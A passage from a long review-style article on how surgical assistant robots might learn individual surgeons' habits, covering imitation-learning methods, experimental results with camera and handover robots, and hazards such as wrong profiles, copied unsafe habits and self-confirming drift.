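where R_i and R_j are the total rewards of the two, and training fits the reward to the rankings. The resulting policy guided an electrocautery tool, which cuts tissue with heat, and succeeded in five of seven physical trials on beef muscle. A surgeon could rank recorded handovers in the same way without ever having to demonstrate one. The simulated tasks used 14,000 sampled rankings each, though, and a formula supplied those rankings. No surgeon would sit through that many.

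### Adversarial imitation: train against a critic

Adversarial imitation skips the separate search for a goal. It trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator D, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the robot rather than the person. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) writes the contest as

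min over θ, max over w: E_robot[log D_w(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D_w(s, a))]

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters w to raise this quantity and the policy's parameters θ to lower it. Ideally, it ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. The robot has to visit the same states as the expert and act like the expert in each, so it is penalised for drifting off course. Ho and Ermon's method avoids the full inner search of inverse reinforcement learning, but the robot still has to practise, so its use in surgery is largely confined to simulation.

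### Four ways to make the policy personal

All three methods can produce a generic model if the demonstrations come from many people. Engineers can then fit that model to one of those people in four main ways, which differ greatly in what the person must do and what they retain.

| Method | What the new user provides | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | Dozens to hundreds of demonstrations | A changed network, or a set of extra weights |
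| Condition it on a vector | A few demonstrations, or a description in words | A short list of numbers |
| Infer a known type | A few observed choices | A probability for each type |
| Ask | About twenty answers | A handful of settings |

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a generic model and continues training it on one person's demonstrations. LoRA, a common way to do this with fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, which then serve as the person's profile.

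The amount of data needed is a problem for surgery. Wang and colleagues needed 64 demonstrations to get a well-prepared model to 65 percent on one simple task. If a gallbladder removal includes two changes from clips to scissors and one use of the retrieval bag, the same surgeon would have to perform 32 operations to provide 64 examples of the change, and 64 operations to provide as many examples of using the bag.

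Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested fine-tuning on simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug on a table with its handle facing outward. They scored each attempt for completing the task and for satisfying the preference. The best generic model, which was given the preference in words but not trained on it, completed 97.5 percent of the tasks with a preference about movement. It scored 24 percent for satisfying those preferences, about the same as a robot that does the task and ignores the preference. After fine-tuning on a dataset that averages more than 100 demonstrations per task, satisfaction across all kinds of preference reached 82 percent. In room layouts that the robot had not seen, satisfaction was 28 percent, so a profile learned in one operating room might not work in another.

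Fine-tuning can also weaken general skills. When Li and colleagues trained a model on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, it completed only 52 percent of the ordinary tasks. A model trained on both kinds of data together completed 91 percent, but it did worse on preferences about movement than a model trained on preferences alone.

In *Towards a Surgeon-in-the-Loop Ophthalmic Robotic Apprentice using Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Gomaa, Mahdy and colleagues (2023) used adversarial imitation to fine-tune a surgical robot in a simulation of the first cut in cataract surgery. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of a score for cutting correctly and a score for resembling the surgeon's demonstrations. The robot practised for five million episodes to learn the cut and another 500,000 to adapt to a surgeon. A surgeon's "style" here meant only which sector of the cornea to cut, which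 is a small part of how a surgeon likes to work. The more closely the robot matched that style, the less often it completed the cut safely.

A fine-tuned network also carries one person's habits over to the next user. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, prevent this with a key, such as a password, for each user. A small network turns the key into a list of multipliers δ, which rescale the signals inside the policy:

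output = f(W · diag(δ) · input + b)

W and b are the layer's ordinary weights, and f is its usual non-linear function. With a user's key, the policy shows that user's habits, and with no key or a wrong one, it is meant to return to generic behaviour. Surgeons who share a robot would need something like this, at least to keep one surgeon's habits from affecting another's operation.

#### A vector for each person

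A policy can take a description of the person as an extra input, written π(a | s, z), where z is a short list of numbers often called a user embedding. The network is the same for everyone, and only z changes from person to person. Because z is short, a few demonstrations may be enough to find it for a new user.

Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, show how a robot can learn such a description without anyone defining it. During training, one network compresses each demonstration into z, and the policy has to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the state and z. Two people who act differently in the same state force z to carry the difference. A second term in the loss keeps the numbers orderly:

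L = L_cloning + λ · average of ( |z_i − z_j| − β · d_ij )²

Here d_ij measures how much demonstrations i and j differ in movement, β sets the scale, and λ sets how much order matters compared with accurate copying. A z halfway between "gentle" and "firm" should therefore produce a medium pressure. The user can then say "a bit more firmly", and a language model picks a new z. The robot learned to wipe a table in simulation from 30 demonstrations at five pressures, and to fold a T-shirt with a person from 15 demonstrations at three degrees of tightness. New users gave no demonstrations, but they could choose only among styles that the training data covered, so a surgeon with an unusual habit might have no suitable z.

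In *Agentic Surgical AI*, Zhan and Moore (2025) represented each surgeon as a vector, a short list of numbers, and had a model use it to predict the surgeon's next gestures in recordings of robotic suturing. Accuracy was 82.4 percent when the model learned each vector from scratch, and 83.9 percent when a language model produced the vector from the surgeon's number and skill rating. Both versions were given the surgeon's identity, so the comparison can't show whether that information improved the predictions. The richer vectors were also the easiest to recognise as part of the training data, so even a short list of numbers may need protection.

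#### Inferring a known type

If people fall into a few groups, the robot only has to work out which group a new user belongs to. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a system on this assumption. They recorded joint-action demonstrations, in which a person and a robot take turns at a shared task. Normally the person would place three screws and the robot would drill them. For the demonstrations the two switched roles, so that people could show the robot when they wanted it to drill. This is a good way to collect responses rather than just motions, though a surgeon might not have the patience to act as the robot's assistant.

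The system sorted the demonstrated sequences into clusters by which actions tended to follow which, and penalized each extra cluster to keep the number small. It then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each cluster. From 54 sequences by 18 people, it found one type who wanted all the screws in place before any drilling and another who wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in place. Three demonstrations were enough to assign a new person to a type, and the assignment agreed with an expert's label 96.5 percent of the time. The two groups were very distinct, which made assignment easy. Surgeons' habits may not divide so cleanly, and someone who wants instruments early but clips late might not fit any type.

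The assignment uses Bayes' rule:

P(type | requests) ∝ P(type) × P(request 1 | type) × P(request 2 | type) × …

In an invented example, type A surgeons ask for scissors after the third clip with probability 0.8 and type B surgeons with probability 0.3. Otherwise they ask for another clip. The robot starts from even odds. Each request for scissors multiplies the odds of type A by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so after three such requests the odds are 19 to 1 and the robot assigns a 95 percent probability to the surgeon being type A.

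Now suppose a type B surgeon takes over and nobody tells the robot. Each request for another clip multiplies the odds that the surgeon is type A by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The robot's belief in type A falls to 84 percent after one such request, 61 percent after two and 31 percent after three. It still favours type A going into the third request, so it would have had scissors ready all three times. Correction would usually take longer, because type B surgeons sometimes ask for scissors too, which pushes the belief back up. On average, the robot would need about six requests before it favoured type B, which is three operations at two requests per operation.

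The update rule that Nikolaidis and colleagues use has a term for the chance that the type changes during the task. If the robot in the example allowed a 10 percent chance of a change before each request, its belief in type A would be 90 percent after three requests for scissors. That belief would fall to 57 percent after one request for clips and 26 percent after a second. The robot would detect the new surgeon one request sooner, but a single unusual request from a type A surgeon would bring its belief close to even. It would be simpler to tell the robot who is operating.

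#### Asking

A robot can learn some preferences without demonstrations. *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (Gupte, Suissa and Edan, 2023) adapts the procedure optometrists use to choose glasses. The robot hands over an object twice with one setting changed, and the user picks the better handover. The algorithm keeps the winner, moves the setting one step and repeats the comparison until the user's choices settle, then goes on to the next setting. The resulting profile has five numbers: the speed of the arm, the three coordinates of the handover point, and how hard the user must pull before the gripper lets go.

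Teaching the robot their preferences took thirty students and researchers about 19 choices and 40 handovers each, or 10 to 12 minutes. A surgeon could do this once, before operating with the robot, and a nurse could read or change any of the five numbers it learned afterwards. Many participants wanted to pull more gently than the lowest setting allowed, but the engineers had set that minimum to keep the grip reliable. Fixed limits on a surgical robot would restrict clinicians' preferences in the same way.

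The procedure tunes one setting at a time, so it can miss preferences that depend on a combination of settings, such as wanting a fast arm only when the handover point is far away. It also covers only how the robot hands something over. The order of instruments depends on what is happening in the operation, and no short series of paired choices could cover every situation. A hospital could sensibly ask the surgeon about the grip and the handover point, and have the robot learn order and timing from recordings.

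### The same act can have several causes

A demonstration shows what a person did, but not why. A surgeon may ask for a fourth clip out of personal preference, because of the patient's anatomy, because everyone used four at the hospital where the surgeon trained, or because a better closing device was missing from the tray. Only preference and training help predict what the surgeon will want in the next operation, and the effect of training might disappear if the surgeon adopted a new department's practice.

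In the example of the two types, three requests for another clip lowered the robot's belief that the surgeon was type A from 95 percent to 31. Suppose instead that no one had taken over, and the type A surgeon had met three wide ducts in a row. If both types ask for another clip on wide ducts 90 percent of the time, those requests carry no information about the surgeon's type, and the belief should stay at 95 percent. A robot that didn't record the width of the duct would still lower it to 31. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would wrongly attribute the requests to the surgeon's type when the wide ducts caused them.

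Inverse reinforcement learning also has this problem, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour and the method picks one partly for mathematical convenience. The vector z has the same problem, because if one surgeon takes most of the difficult cases, z will reflect the patients as well as the surgeon.

It's also unclear whose preferences a recording of assistance reflects. A surgeon may accept scissors tip up every day only because the nurse always passes them that way. The robot would then learn the nurse's habit as if it were the surgeon's preference. The surgeon's own preference might show only in a small turn of the wrist after each handover, if the cameras catch it.

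Li and colleagues found that a robot learned preferences better when its training also included the same tasks in the same layouts without any preference, even though the total amount of data stayed about the same. The extra examples show what the situation alone calls for. Surgery can't provide exactly this comparison, because two surgeons can't remove the same gallbladder. The nearest substitute is a set of recordings of different surgeons operating on similar patients in one hospital, with notes on anatomy and the available instruments. Even good comparisons may not be enough for today's models. Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences combined and on one of them alone, then tested it on the other. It completed 37.5 percent of the tasks and satisfied the preference in none.

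A robot could also learn preferences by asking questions. *PARAssist* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes a system that watched people arrange objects and then asked them questions to identify the general preference behind the arrangement. After an operation, a robotic scrub nurse could ask whether the fourth clip was for this patient or for every patient. The surgeon could answer in a few seconds, whereas learning this from recordings alone might take dozens of operations.

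## What have experiments with personalised assistants found?

Few researchers have tested a surgical robot that learns one person's habits, and those tests used phantoms, simulations or recordings. Colan and colleagues selected 32 studies from 555 articles for their review, keeping only those that measured some effect on the people involved or their performance. About 62 percent used phantoms, 19 percent simulation and 19 percent tissue outside the body. None took place in patients, but the review's selection criteria mention only those three kinds of test, so it may have missed a clinical trial.

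Colan and colleagues list surgeons' preferences as a challenge in 20 of these studies, but they describe only two as learning preferences from demonstrations, and both concern robots that hold the camera. In a third study, researchers analysed videos and consulted surgeons to work out how the camera should track instruments, which probably captures surgeons' general preferences rather than one surgeon's. The reviewers also criticise existing methods for often needing extensive tuning for each user or a long adaptation period, which is impractical in a hospital.

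### A camera robot that improved with experience

The most substantial experiment is one of those two camera studies. *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery* (Wagner, Bihlmaier and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that holds the laparoscope and learns where to point it. The team is from Heidelberg and is separate from the Munich group behind the robotic scrub nurse. One surgeon performed 36 rectal resections on a phantom with a colon made of cloth, cotton wool and latex. Rectal resection is demanding for a camera holder because it ranges over three quarters of the abdomen and finishes in the narrow pelvis.

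The robot learned to judge views rather than copy camera movements. A surgical expert labelled recorded views as good, neutral or poor. A view was good if the surgeon could work comfortably and the region of interest was in the centre, and poor if the surgeon could not do the task at all. The researchers used these labels to train classifiers that predict the quality of a view from the positions of the camera and instruments, with separate classifiers for different steps of the operation. During surgery the robot scored possible camera positions and moved to a better one. Somebody had to tell it which step was under way, and the surgeon could take over at any time by hand or on a touch display.

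The surgeon first did 20 operations with a human camera holder. The last 12 of these, after the surgeon had got used to the phantom, took 1,325 seconds on average. Five operations with a simple three-jointed robot followed, and then 11 with a more flexible arm, in three stages:

| Stage | Operations | What the robot had learned from | Duration | Good views | Poor views | Surgeon takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
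| First | 5 | Human camera work | 1,704 s | 38.6% | 7.9% | 21.8 |
| Second | 5 | The five operations with the simpler robot | 1,406 s | 49.4% | 4.1% | 10.4 |
| Third | 1 | The first two stages | 1,197 s | 56.2% | 2.8% | 14 |

The third stage is weak evidence that the robot became faster than a practised human team, because it was a single operation and its time was within one standard deviation (144 seconds) of the human team's average. The surgeon also took over more often in that operation than in the second stage. Even the fall in duration from the first stage to the second was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The drop in takeovers from 21.8 to 10.4 is much more convincing, as is the rise in the share of time the robot guided the camera by itself, from 62 to 85 percent.

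This improvement probably came from the surgeon's corrections to a robot, which were included in the second stage's training data. That stage used only five operations, while the first used at least 12 human-guided ones, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. At first the robot never zoomed, so the surgeon had to direct it closer by hand. After the researchers trained it on operations that included those corrections, it zoomed in by itself. The robot did learn from experience, but every surgeon needs the camera to zoom in sometimes, so this is weak evidence that it learned personal preferences.

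It's also unclear whose preferences the robot learned. A second expert rated the views live, because rating them would have distracted the operating surgeon. Ratings of this kind both trained the robot and measured its progress, so the rise in good views shows that the robot got better at producing views that a rater liked. Only the takeovers reflect what the operating surgeon thought of the view.

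The surgeon was learning too. Over the first eight operations, all with the same human camera holder, operating time fell from 4,265 seconds to 1,465. Wagner and colleagues argue that this learning had finished before the robot arrived, which seems right for the operation itself. But they concede that shorter operations may also result from a surgeon learning to work with the robot. They leave adaptation to different surgeons for future work, and with only one surgeon, we can't tell which parts of the robot's behaviour would have suited another surgeon equally well.

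### Newer camera robots take requests

Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) have since made it easier for surgeons to tell a camera robot what they want, by training one to respond to six spoken requests. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, they argue that a robot can't always infer the desired camera movement from the picture, because it depends on what the surgeon intends to do next. Using the same type of phantom, they trained a single policy by behavioural cloning on 235 demonstrations, about 40 minutes of recording, and tested each request ten times.

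| Request | Successes in ten tries | Time, person steering | Time, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a region | 10 | 7.4 s | 9.4 s |
| Give an overview | 10 | 6.9 s | 7.4 s |
| Find the instrument tip | 8 | 8.0 s | 15.3 s |
| Follow the instrument tip | 8 | 13.1 s | 34.7 s |
| Level the horizon | 5 | 9.7 s | 36.0 s |
| Stop | 10 | n/a | n/a |

The robot does worst on tasks that require memory, because its policy receives only the current pair of stereo images and can't tell where it has already searched or which way it has just moved. When levelling the horizon, it also has no clear sign inside the abdomen of which way is up. A profile of the surgeon would not solve either problem.

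Much of what makes a good camera view is probably the same for all surgeons. *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation* (2026) reports how surgeons rated the importance of criteria such as a steady picture, a level horizon, smooth movement and keeping all active instruments in view. A robot that gets better at these will please nearly all surgeons, but in an experiment with only one surgeon, the improvement would look like adaptation to that surgeon.

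Other recent work also doesn't account for differences between individual surgeons. *Semantic-Coupled Perception Framework for Autonomous Laparoscope Control* (2026) sorts current methods into direct commands by voice, head or gaze, methods that follow the instruments, and methods that respond to the surgical task. None of these categories depends on who is operating. In a cadaver experiment by Cho and colleagues, a humanoid robot holding the endoscope adjusted to the surgeon's cues, but only because a person was controlling it.

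### Copying where a surgeon cuts

The clearest measurement of the possible downsides of personalisation comes from a simulated cataract operation by Gomaa and colleagues. They varied how heavily the robot was rewarded for cutting correctly and for resembling the demonstrations. Each "surgeon" was a set of expert demonstrations on one side of the eye. The table gives the share of cuts on the demonstrated side.

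| Weight on imitation | Weight on cutting correctly | Left-side demonstrations | Right-side demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 84% |

The starting figures are so unequal because the eye model's left sector covers only a quarter of the target. A random cut would land there 25 percent of the time, and the robot without personalisation cuts there only slightly more often. Equal weights produced no personalisation.

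Full imitation changed where the robot cut, but it also lowered the rate of safe completion, meaning a proper cut with no damage to other parts of the eye, from 99.4 to 83.5 percent. Failures therefore rose from roughly one in 170 to one in six. This is not very surprising, because the robot had learned to cut safely beforehand but, under full imitation, received no penalty for cutting the wrong tissue while it adapted, and it partly lost the skill. The experiment shows what can happen when style and safety are traded off within one reward and the engineers give safety less weight, but it doesn't show that a surgeon's style is inherently unsafe.

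Gomaa and colleagues defend the trade-off by pointing out that agreement with the right-side demonstrations rose by 16.6 percent, slightly more than the 16 percent fall in safe completion. Both figures are relative changes. In percentage points, agreement rose by 12 and safe completion fell by 16. The fall in safe completion also matters more, because a damaged iris is an injury, whereas a cut on the less favoured side is only an inconvenience.

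The robot also seems to have learned less than the headline figures suggest, and the simplest reading is that it learned only which side to cut. The researchers divided each side into three sectors and reported how often the robot hit the one demonstrated. On the left, full imitation raised these rates from 7, 11 and 10 percent to 18, 28 and 24 percent. However, the three rates add up to the overall rate for the left side both before and after, and each sector's share of the left-side cuts barely changed. The middle sector, for example, received 39 percent of them before and 40 percent after. The same is true on the right.

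A surgeon could convey that much by saying "left". Demonstrations are worth the effort for habits that are hard to put into words, and this experiment didn't include any such habits.

### Predicting a surgeon's gestures

Zhan and Moore used recordings of real surgeons from JIGSAWS, a public dataset in which eight surgeons of differing skill perform exercises on a bench model with a da Vinci robot. The researchers scrambled sequences of five suturing gestures, such as positioning the needle, and had their model restore them. The model also received features from the video and the name of the task. Restoring these sequences is closer to recognising what a surgeon is doing than to anticipating what the surgeon will need.

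Accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.4 percent with vectors learned from scratch to 83.9 percent with vectors that a language model made from each surgeon's number and average skill score. The researchers give no margin of error. Every version was given the surgeon's identity, so the rise isn't a gain from personalisation.

A third version, whose vectors came from the surgeon's number alone, reached 83.3 percent, and adding the skill score raised that by 0.6 points. The score may help the model tell novices from experts rather than one expert from another. In the best version, surgeons of similar skill ended up with similar vectors, which Zhan and Moore take as a sign that the vectors capture skill. But this similarity was almost inevitable, because the text used to produce the vectors included the skill score.

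Their finding that richer vectors are easier to recognise as part of the training data comes from a simulated attack, which was almost perfect against the best-performing version:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon number and skill score | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Surgeon number only | 0.889 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
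| Learned from scratch | 0.889 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.469 |

The two lower rows suggest that the test was tiny, because an accuracy of 0.889 equals eight correct answers out of nine. Suppose the attacker judged nine vectors, one of them from the training data. If it identified that vector but wrongly flagged one other, it would get exactly the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 in the middle row. If it called all nine synthetic, it would miss the training vector and still score 0.889, as in the bottom row.

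The last column suggests that the test was slightly larger. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen real vector above a randomly chosen synthetic one, with ties counting as half. With one real vector and eight synthetic ones, AUC can be 0.4375 or 0.5 but nothing in between. Two real vectors and 16 synthetic ones make 32 pairs, and 15 of 32 is 0.469. The smallest test that fits both rows has 18 vectors, two of them real, so the difference between a dangerous profile and a harmless one depends on how the attack classified a couple of surgeons.

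The top row's scores are inconsistent with each other and with a test of that size. Precision of 0.998 and recall of 1.000 give an F1 of 0.999, not 0.988. This may be a typing error, but averaging over repeated runs can't explain it, because F1 is never lower than precision when the attack finds every real vector. A precision of 0.998 in a single test would also require the attacker to label at least 400 vectors as real, and the dataset has eight surgeons. The researchers must have tested this version differently or pooled many repeats, so the rows are not comparable.

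The design of the attack is a bigger weakness than the arithmetic. The vectors from outside the training data were synthetic, so the attacker only had to tell real profiles from artificial ones. A hospital would want to know whether someone could recognise a particular surgeon's profile among those of other real surgeons. That may well be easy, because the best version starts from a phrase containing the surgeon's number and score, and anyone with the same language model could encode the likely phrases and look for a match. The privacy concern is reasonable, but these figures add little evidence for it.

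### Tuning handovers for thirty people

In the experiment closest to a scrub nurse's work, Gupte and colleagues had thirty people tune a robot's handovers. None of them was a surgeon, and every handover used the same object. Each person did five handovers before tuning, at near-average settings that were the same for everyone, and five afterwards at their own settings. The researchers compared the two sets.

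After tuning, the robot spent less of its time idle, and the delays between the robot's actions and the human's became shorter. The human spent a larger share of the time idle, which the researchers count as a sign of fluency, though a surgeon might disagree. Participants rated the process highly, but their ratings of fluency had almost no correlation with the measured changes.

Some of the improvement could come from practice, because all the participants did about 40 handovers between the first measurement and the second, and no comparison group practised without tuning. The starting settings could also explain it. As a group, participants wanted the robot faster, closer and lower than average, with a lighter grip. If nearly everyone moves a setting in the same direction, the default was poor, and a better one would have helped people who never tuned anything. The side of the handover was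 even easier to predict, since 22 people left it in the centre and the eight who moved it all chose the side of their dominant hand.

The researchers ran one test of whether the settings were personal. They showed each participant five pairs of handovers, one with the participant's own settings and one with a single setting slightly changed, and asked which was theirs. Participants were right 3.19 times out of five on average, where guessing would give 2.5. With 30 people, that difference is too large to put down to luck. They were best at recognising their own speed, which they got right 75 percent of the time. For position the figure was 53 percent, close to guessing. So people have individual preferences about speed that they can feel, but small differences in where the robot holds out an object seem to matter little to them. A surgeon who is looking at a screen and reaching out blindly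 could be more sensitive to position than a student watching the arm.

### Moving the arm out of the way

Some of the newest work on adaptive robots in the operating room involves no personalisation. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* (Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that holds a laparoscope and moves to make room for staff. The arm has seven joints, one more than it needs, so its elbow can swing to the side while the laparoscope stays still. A camera estimates how far away the nearest person is. Beyond 80 centimetres, the arm keeps its normal posture. As the person comes closer, it tilts away, reaching its full tilt at 45 centimetres. If people stand on both sides, it stops adjusting.

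The robot learned by trial and error in a mock operating room, reacting to recordings of a person walking up and moving away. In tests with a live person, it moved in the right direction about 90 percent of the time and was within five degrees of the intended angle 73 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the reward used in training. There were no collisions. The arm sometimes made small movements when it should have been still, which the researchers think could undermine confidence in it.

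The robot did not learn individual preferences, because the researchers had written the ideal angle into the reward as a formula based on distance. The same 80 centimetres applies to every nurse, however close to the arm they like to work. Renedo-Alonso and colleagues suggest future work on policies that users could adjust to their preferences. They have not yet tested whether the movement improves anyone's posture or feels safe.

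### Personalisation, more data or practice?

None of these experiments had each surgeon work with three robots: one with the surgeon's own profile, one with a colleague's, and a generic one trained on an equal amount of data. This comparison would show how much of a gain comes from personalisation. If a surgeon does just as well with the colleague's profile, the robot has become better at the job in general rather than adapted to that surgeon. Each surgeon would use the robots in random order, so that practice doesn't favour whichever robot comes last.

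The cataract figures allow a rough comparison between robots trained on different people's demonstrations. The robot that learned from left-side demonstrations cut on the left 70 percent of the time. The one that learned from right-side demonstrations cut on the right 84 percent of the time, so it presumably cut on the left in the other 16 percent. Their training differed only in whose demonstrations they saw, so the difference of 54 percentage points is an effect of personalisation. In household-robot tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on demonstrations also greatly improved how often a robot satisfied a preference. Robots can therefore learn a preference that engineers have defined in advance, at least in simulation. It is still unknown whether surgeons' real habits are distinct and stable enough to learn, and whether learning them helps anyone.

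Practice can easily have a larger effect than the robot's learning. The Heidelberg surgeon saved 2,800 seconds over eight operations with the same human camera holder, while the robot's whole course of learning saved about 500 seconds. Better general skill also accounts for at least part of the robot's gain, as the zooming shows.

More data from any competent person would also fix many of the failures that surgeons notice. When Wang and colleagues trained a robot to catch the thread after each stitch, one of their policies broke down into aimless or repetitive movement in 25 to 30 percent of tests after 32 or 64 demonstrations. This largely stopped with more than about 128. More demonstrations hardly changed another kind of error. Even with all 160, every policy misjudged the distance to the thread in 20 to 35 percent of tests, which the researchers attribute to what the cameras can see.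 Neither problem is related to the surgeon's preferences, and either would harm a personalised robot's performance as much as a generic one's.

Measuring the effect of a personal profile would take larger experiments than anyone has run. Suppose that a surgeon's own profile saves one minute per phantom operation compared with a colleague's, and that durations vary as much as they did with the practised human team in Heidelberg. Researchers would need about 90 operations with each profile to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. The Heidelberg researchers ran 16 operations with robots in total. Counting how often the surgeon takes over would be more practical. If the right profile prevented three takeovers per operation, and the number varied by about three between operations, 16 operations with each profile would be enough.

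## What can go wrong when a robot learns one person's habits?

Any surgical robot can drop an instrument, press too hard or stop working, and one that learns a single surgeon's habits adds further hazards. Experiments have measured only one of these. The simulated cataract robot became less safe because its engineers rewarded it mainly for copying a surgeon's style. Most of what we can say about the other hazards comes from how the learning methods work and from what already goes wrong in operating rooms.

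| Hazard | Cause | What the team sees | Possible harm | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong profile | Another surgeon takes over, or a trainee operates under a consultant's name | Offers that suit somebody else | Delay, or a misleading cue to the trainee | Check who is at the table; watch for a run of refused offers |
| Circumstance learned as a preference | Recordings leave out the reason for an action | Odd offers in ordinary cases | Wrong instrument at a critical moment | Compare similar patients; ask the surgeon |
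| Unsafe habit copied | The person does it regularly | Nothing unusual | Needlestick injury, infection, retained item | Audit the robot against hospital rules |
| Emergency missing from the data | One person's recordings contain too few | Routine offers during a crisis | Delay when seconds matter | Rehearse emergencies on a phantom |
| Drift | People accept what the robot offers, and it learns from that | Fewer corrections | A habit that nobody chose | Compare with recordings from before the robot |

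Unsafe habits and drift are probably the hardest to notice, because the robot seems to be doing exactly what the surgeon wants.

### Whose profile is running?

A robot that took the surgeon's name from the operating list could identify the wrong person. In a teaching hospital, the list may give the consultant's name while a trainee does much of the operation, and the two may swap several times. If the robot had to infer the swap from requests alone, it could take several operations to notice.

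The hospital's records might not help much if they are as incomplete as nurses' records of changeovers were in one study. For *Undertaking the surgical count*, Warwick, Gillespie and colleagues observed nurses during 28 operations at a public hospital in Western Australia. Under the Australian standard, nurses should record the time when one relieves another, but they did so in only 2 of the 11 operations where this applied.

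Recording operations under the wrong name also distorts what the robot learns from them. If a trainee does a third of the operations recorded under a consultant's name, the consultant's profile becomes a blend of two people's habits. The robot's offers may influence the trainee as well. If the robot has the scissors ready after the third clip, the trainee could think the consultant would cut now, even if this duct needs a fourth clip.

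### Emergencies missing from the recordings

Suppose a certain kind of serious bleeding happens in one operation in 200. If a hospital has recorded 100 operations by one surgeon, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them includes such bleeding. The pooled recordings of 20 such surgeons would contain about ten examples. A robot that gives more weight to one person's data therefore gives less to the rare events that only the pool contains. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities the generic model already had, as it did in the household-robot tests.

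Robots often fail when a situation looks unlike their training data. Two physical trials failed in the electrocautery experiment by Karimi and colleagues. In both, the three-dimensional scan of the tissue differed from those used in training, and the tool stopped just short of its target. That failure was fairly harmless, but a robotic scrub nurse that didn't recognise a bleed might keep holding out the clip applier because the surgeon usually wants it at that point.

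### A profile that confirms itself

Once a robot is in use, its recordings show how the surgeon works with the robot. Suppose a surgeon would like a curved instrument tip down in 60 percent of handovers and tip up in 40 percent. When it arrives the other way round, the surgeon turns it half the time and otherwise accepts it. A robot that always passes the instrument tip up would go uncorrected in 70 percent of handovers (40 plus half of 60), and one that always passes it tip down would go uncorrected in 80 percent. Each robot's data would seem to confirm its starting guess, so the two robots could build opposite profiles of the same surgeon.

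Over time, a surgeon may stop turning the instruments that the robot hands over the wrong way up, and corrections will become rarer. Counting corrections is a convenient way to measure progress in an experiment, but the count falls whether the robot has adapted to the surgeon or the surgeon has adapted to the robot. An instrument's orientation matters little, but the same process could change how many clips a surgeon places.

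Nobody appears to have measured this kind of drift in a surgical robot. *Retained Surgical Items* (Gibbs and Romano, 2025), a primer on objects that surgeons leave inside patients by mistake, describes a similar drift in people. Gibbs and Romano write that when miscounts happen often, staff come to see them as normal, which they call "normalization of deviance". A profile could make this worse by storing the changed practice and passing it on to staff who never knew the original.

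### Unsafe habits: sharps and counts

Passing blades and needles in a tray is usually called the hands-free technique, and the tray serves as a neutral zone. The American College of Surgeons allows an exception when the surgeon must not look away at a critical moment. The nurse may then hand the sharp directly to the surgeon, but the surgeon still returns it through the neutral zone.

A robot could easily mistake this exception for a preference. If the recordings don't show why the nurse handed over a blade directly, the robot may conclude that this surgeon likes to take blades by hand, and pass them that way throughout the operation. Other surgeons do prefer to take every blade by hand, and a robot that learned this correctly would still be copying an unsafe habit.

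Such habits are common. Reported compliance with the hands-free technique ranges from 5 to 84 percent. *Efficacy of a Novel Intraoperative Engineered Sharps Injury Prevention Device* (Jenny, Reategui Via y Rada and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure of 88,320 needlestick injuries a year during operations. The American College of Surgeons calls the evidence that the technique prevents injuries inconclusive, so a surgeon who ignores it is not necessarily reckless. But the hospital should decide whether to drop the rule, rather than have a robot drop it for one surgeon at a time.

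Shortened counts are more serious for patients. Warwick and colleagues checked 1,268 steps of the counting process against the Australian standard and found that nurses followed it in 60 percent, but almost half of the departures concerned the paper lists that come with instrument trays. In the core steps of the count, they followed it about 83 percent of the time.

Some of the departures were still worrying. Surgeons interrupted counts to ask for instruments, and nurses often carried on from where they had stopped instead of starting again. Some nurses threw items away after the second count and recorded them as correct in the third, calling this a "time saver". In one operation the final count didn't match, and the circulating nurse added the extra items to the sheet. The study covers one hospital over two weeks and can't show how many of these shortcuts would lead to harm.

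A robot could undermine the surgical count. Suppose a surgeon usually starts to close the wound before the nurses have finished counting. A robot with a cloned policy would learn to hold out the closing suture at that point, even while two nurses were still looking for a swab, and the surgeon might think the robot was anticipating the next step very well.

The habit may also be shared across the whole hospital. *Surgical counting* describes a hospital in Recife, Brazil, where before December 2017 surgeons could "dismiss" the count and staff did not routinely count instruments or needles. A generic model trained there would have the same gap as every personal profile, and comparing surgeons would not reveal it.

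### What can software filter out?

Engineers have several ways of dealing with poor demonstrations. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes methods that estimate a confidence score for each piece of data, rank whole demonstrations by quality, or learn during training how much weight each deserves. These methods can work well. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), policies trained on demonstrations selected by an automatic score did better than policies trained on the whole mixed set, and about as well as policies trained on demonstrations selected by their true quality.

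But this kind of score is most likely to catch clumsy work. A nurse who has passed blades from hand to hand for twenty years does it quickly and smoothly, so a filter would probably keep those recordings and throw out those of a beginner who uses the tray correctly but hesitantly.

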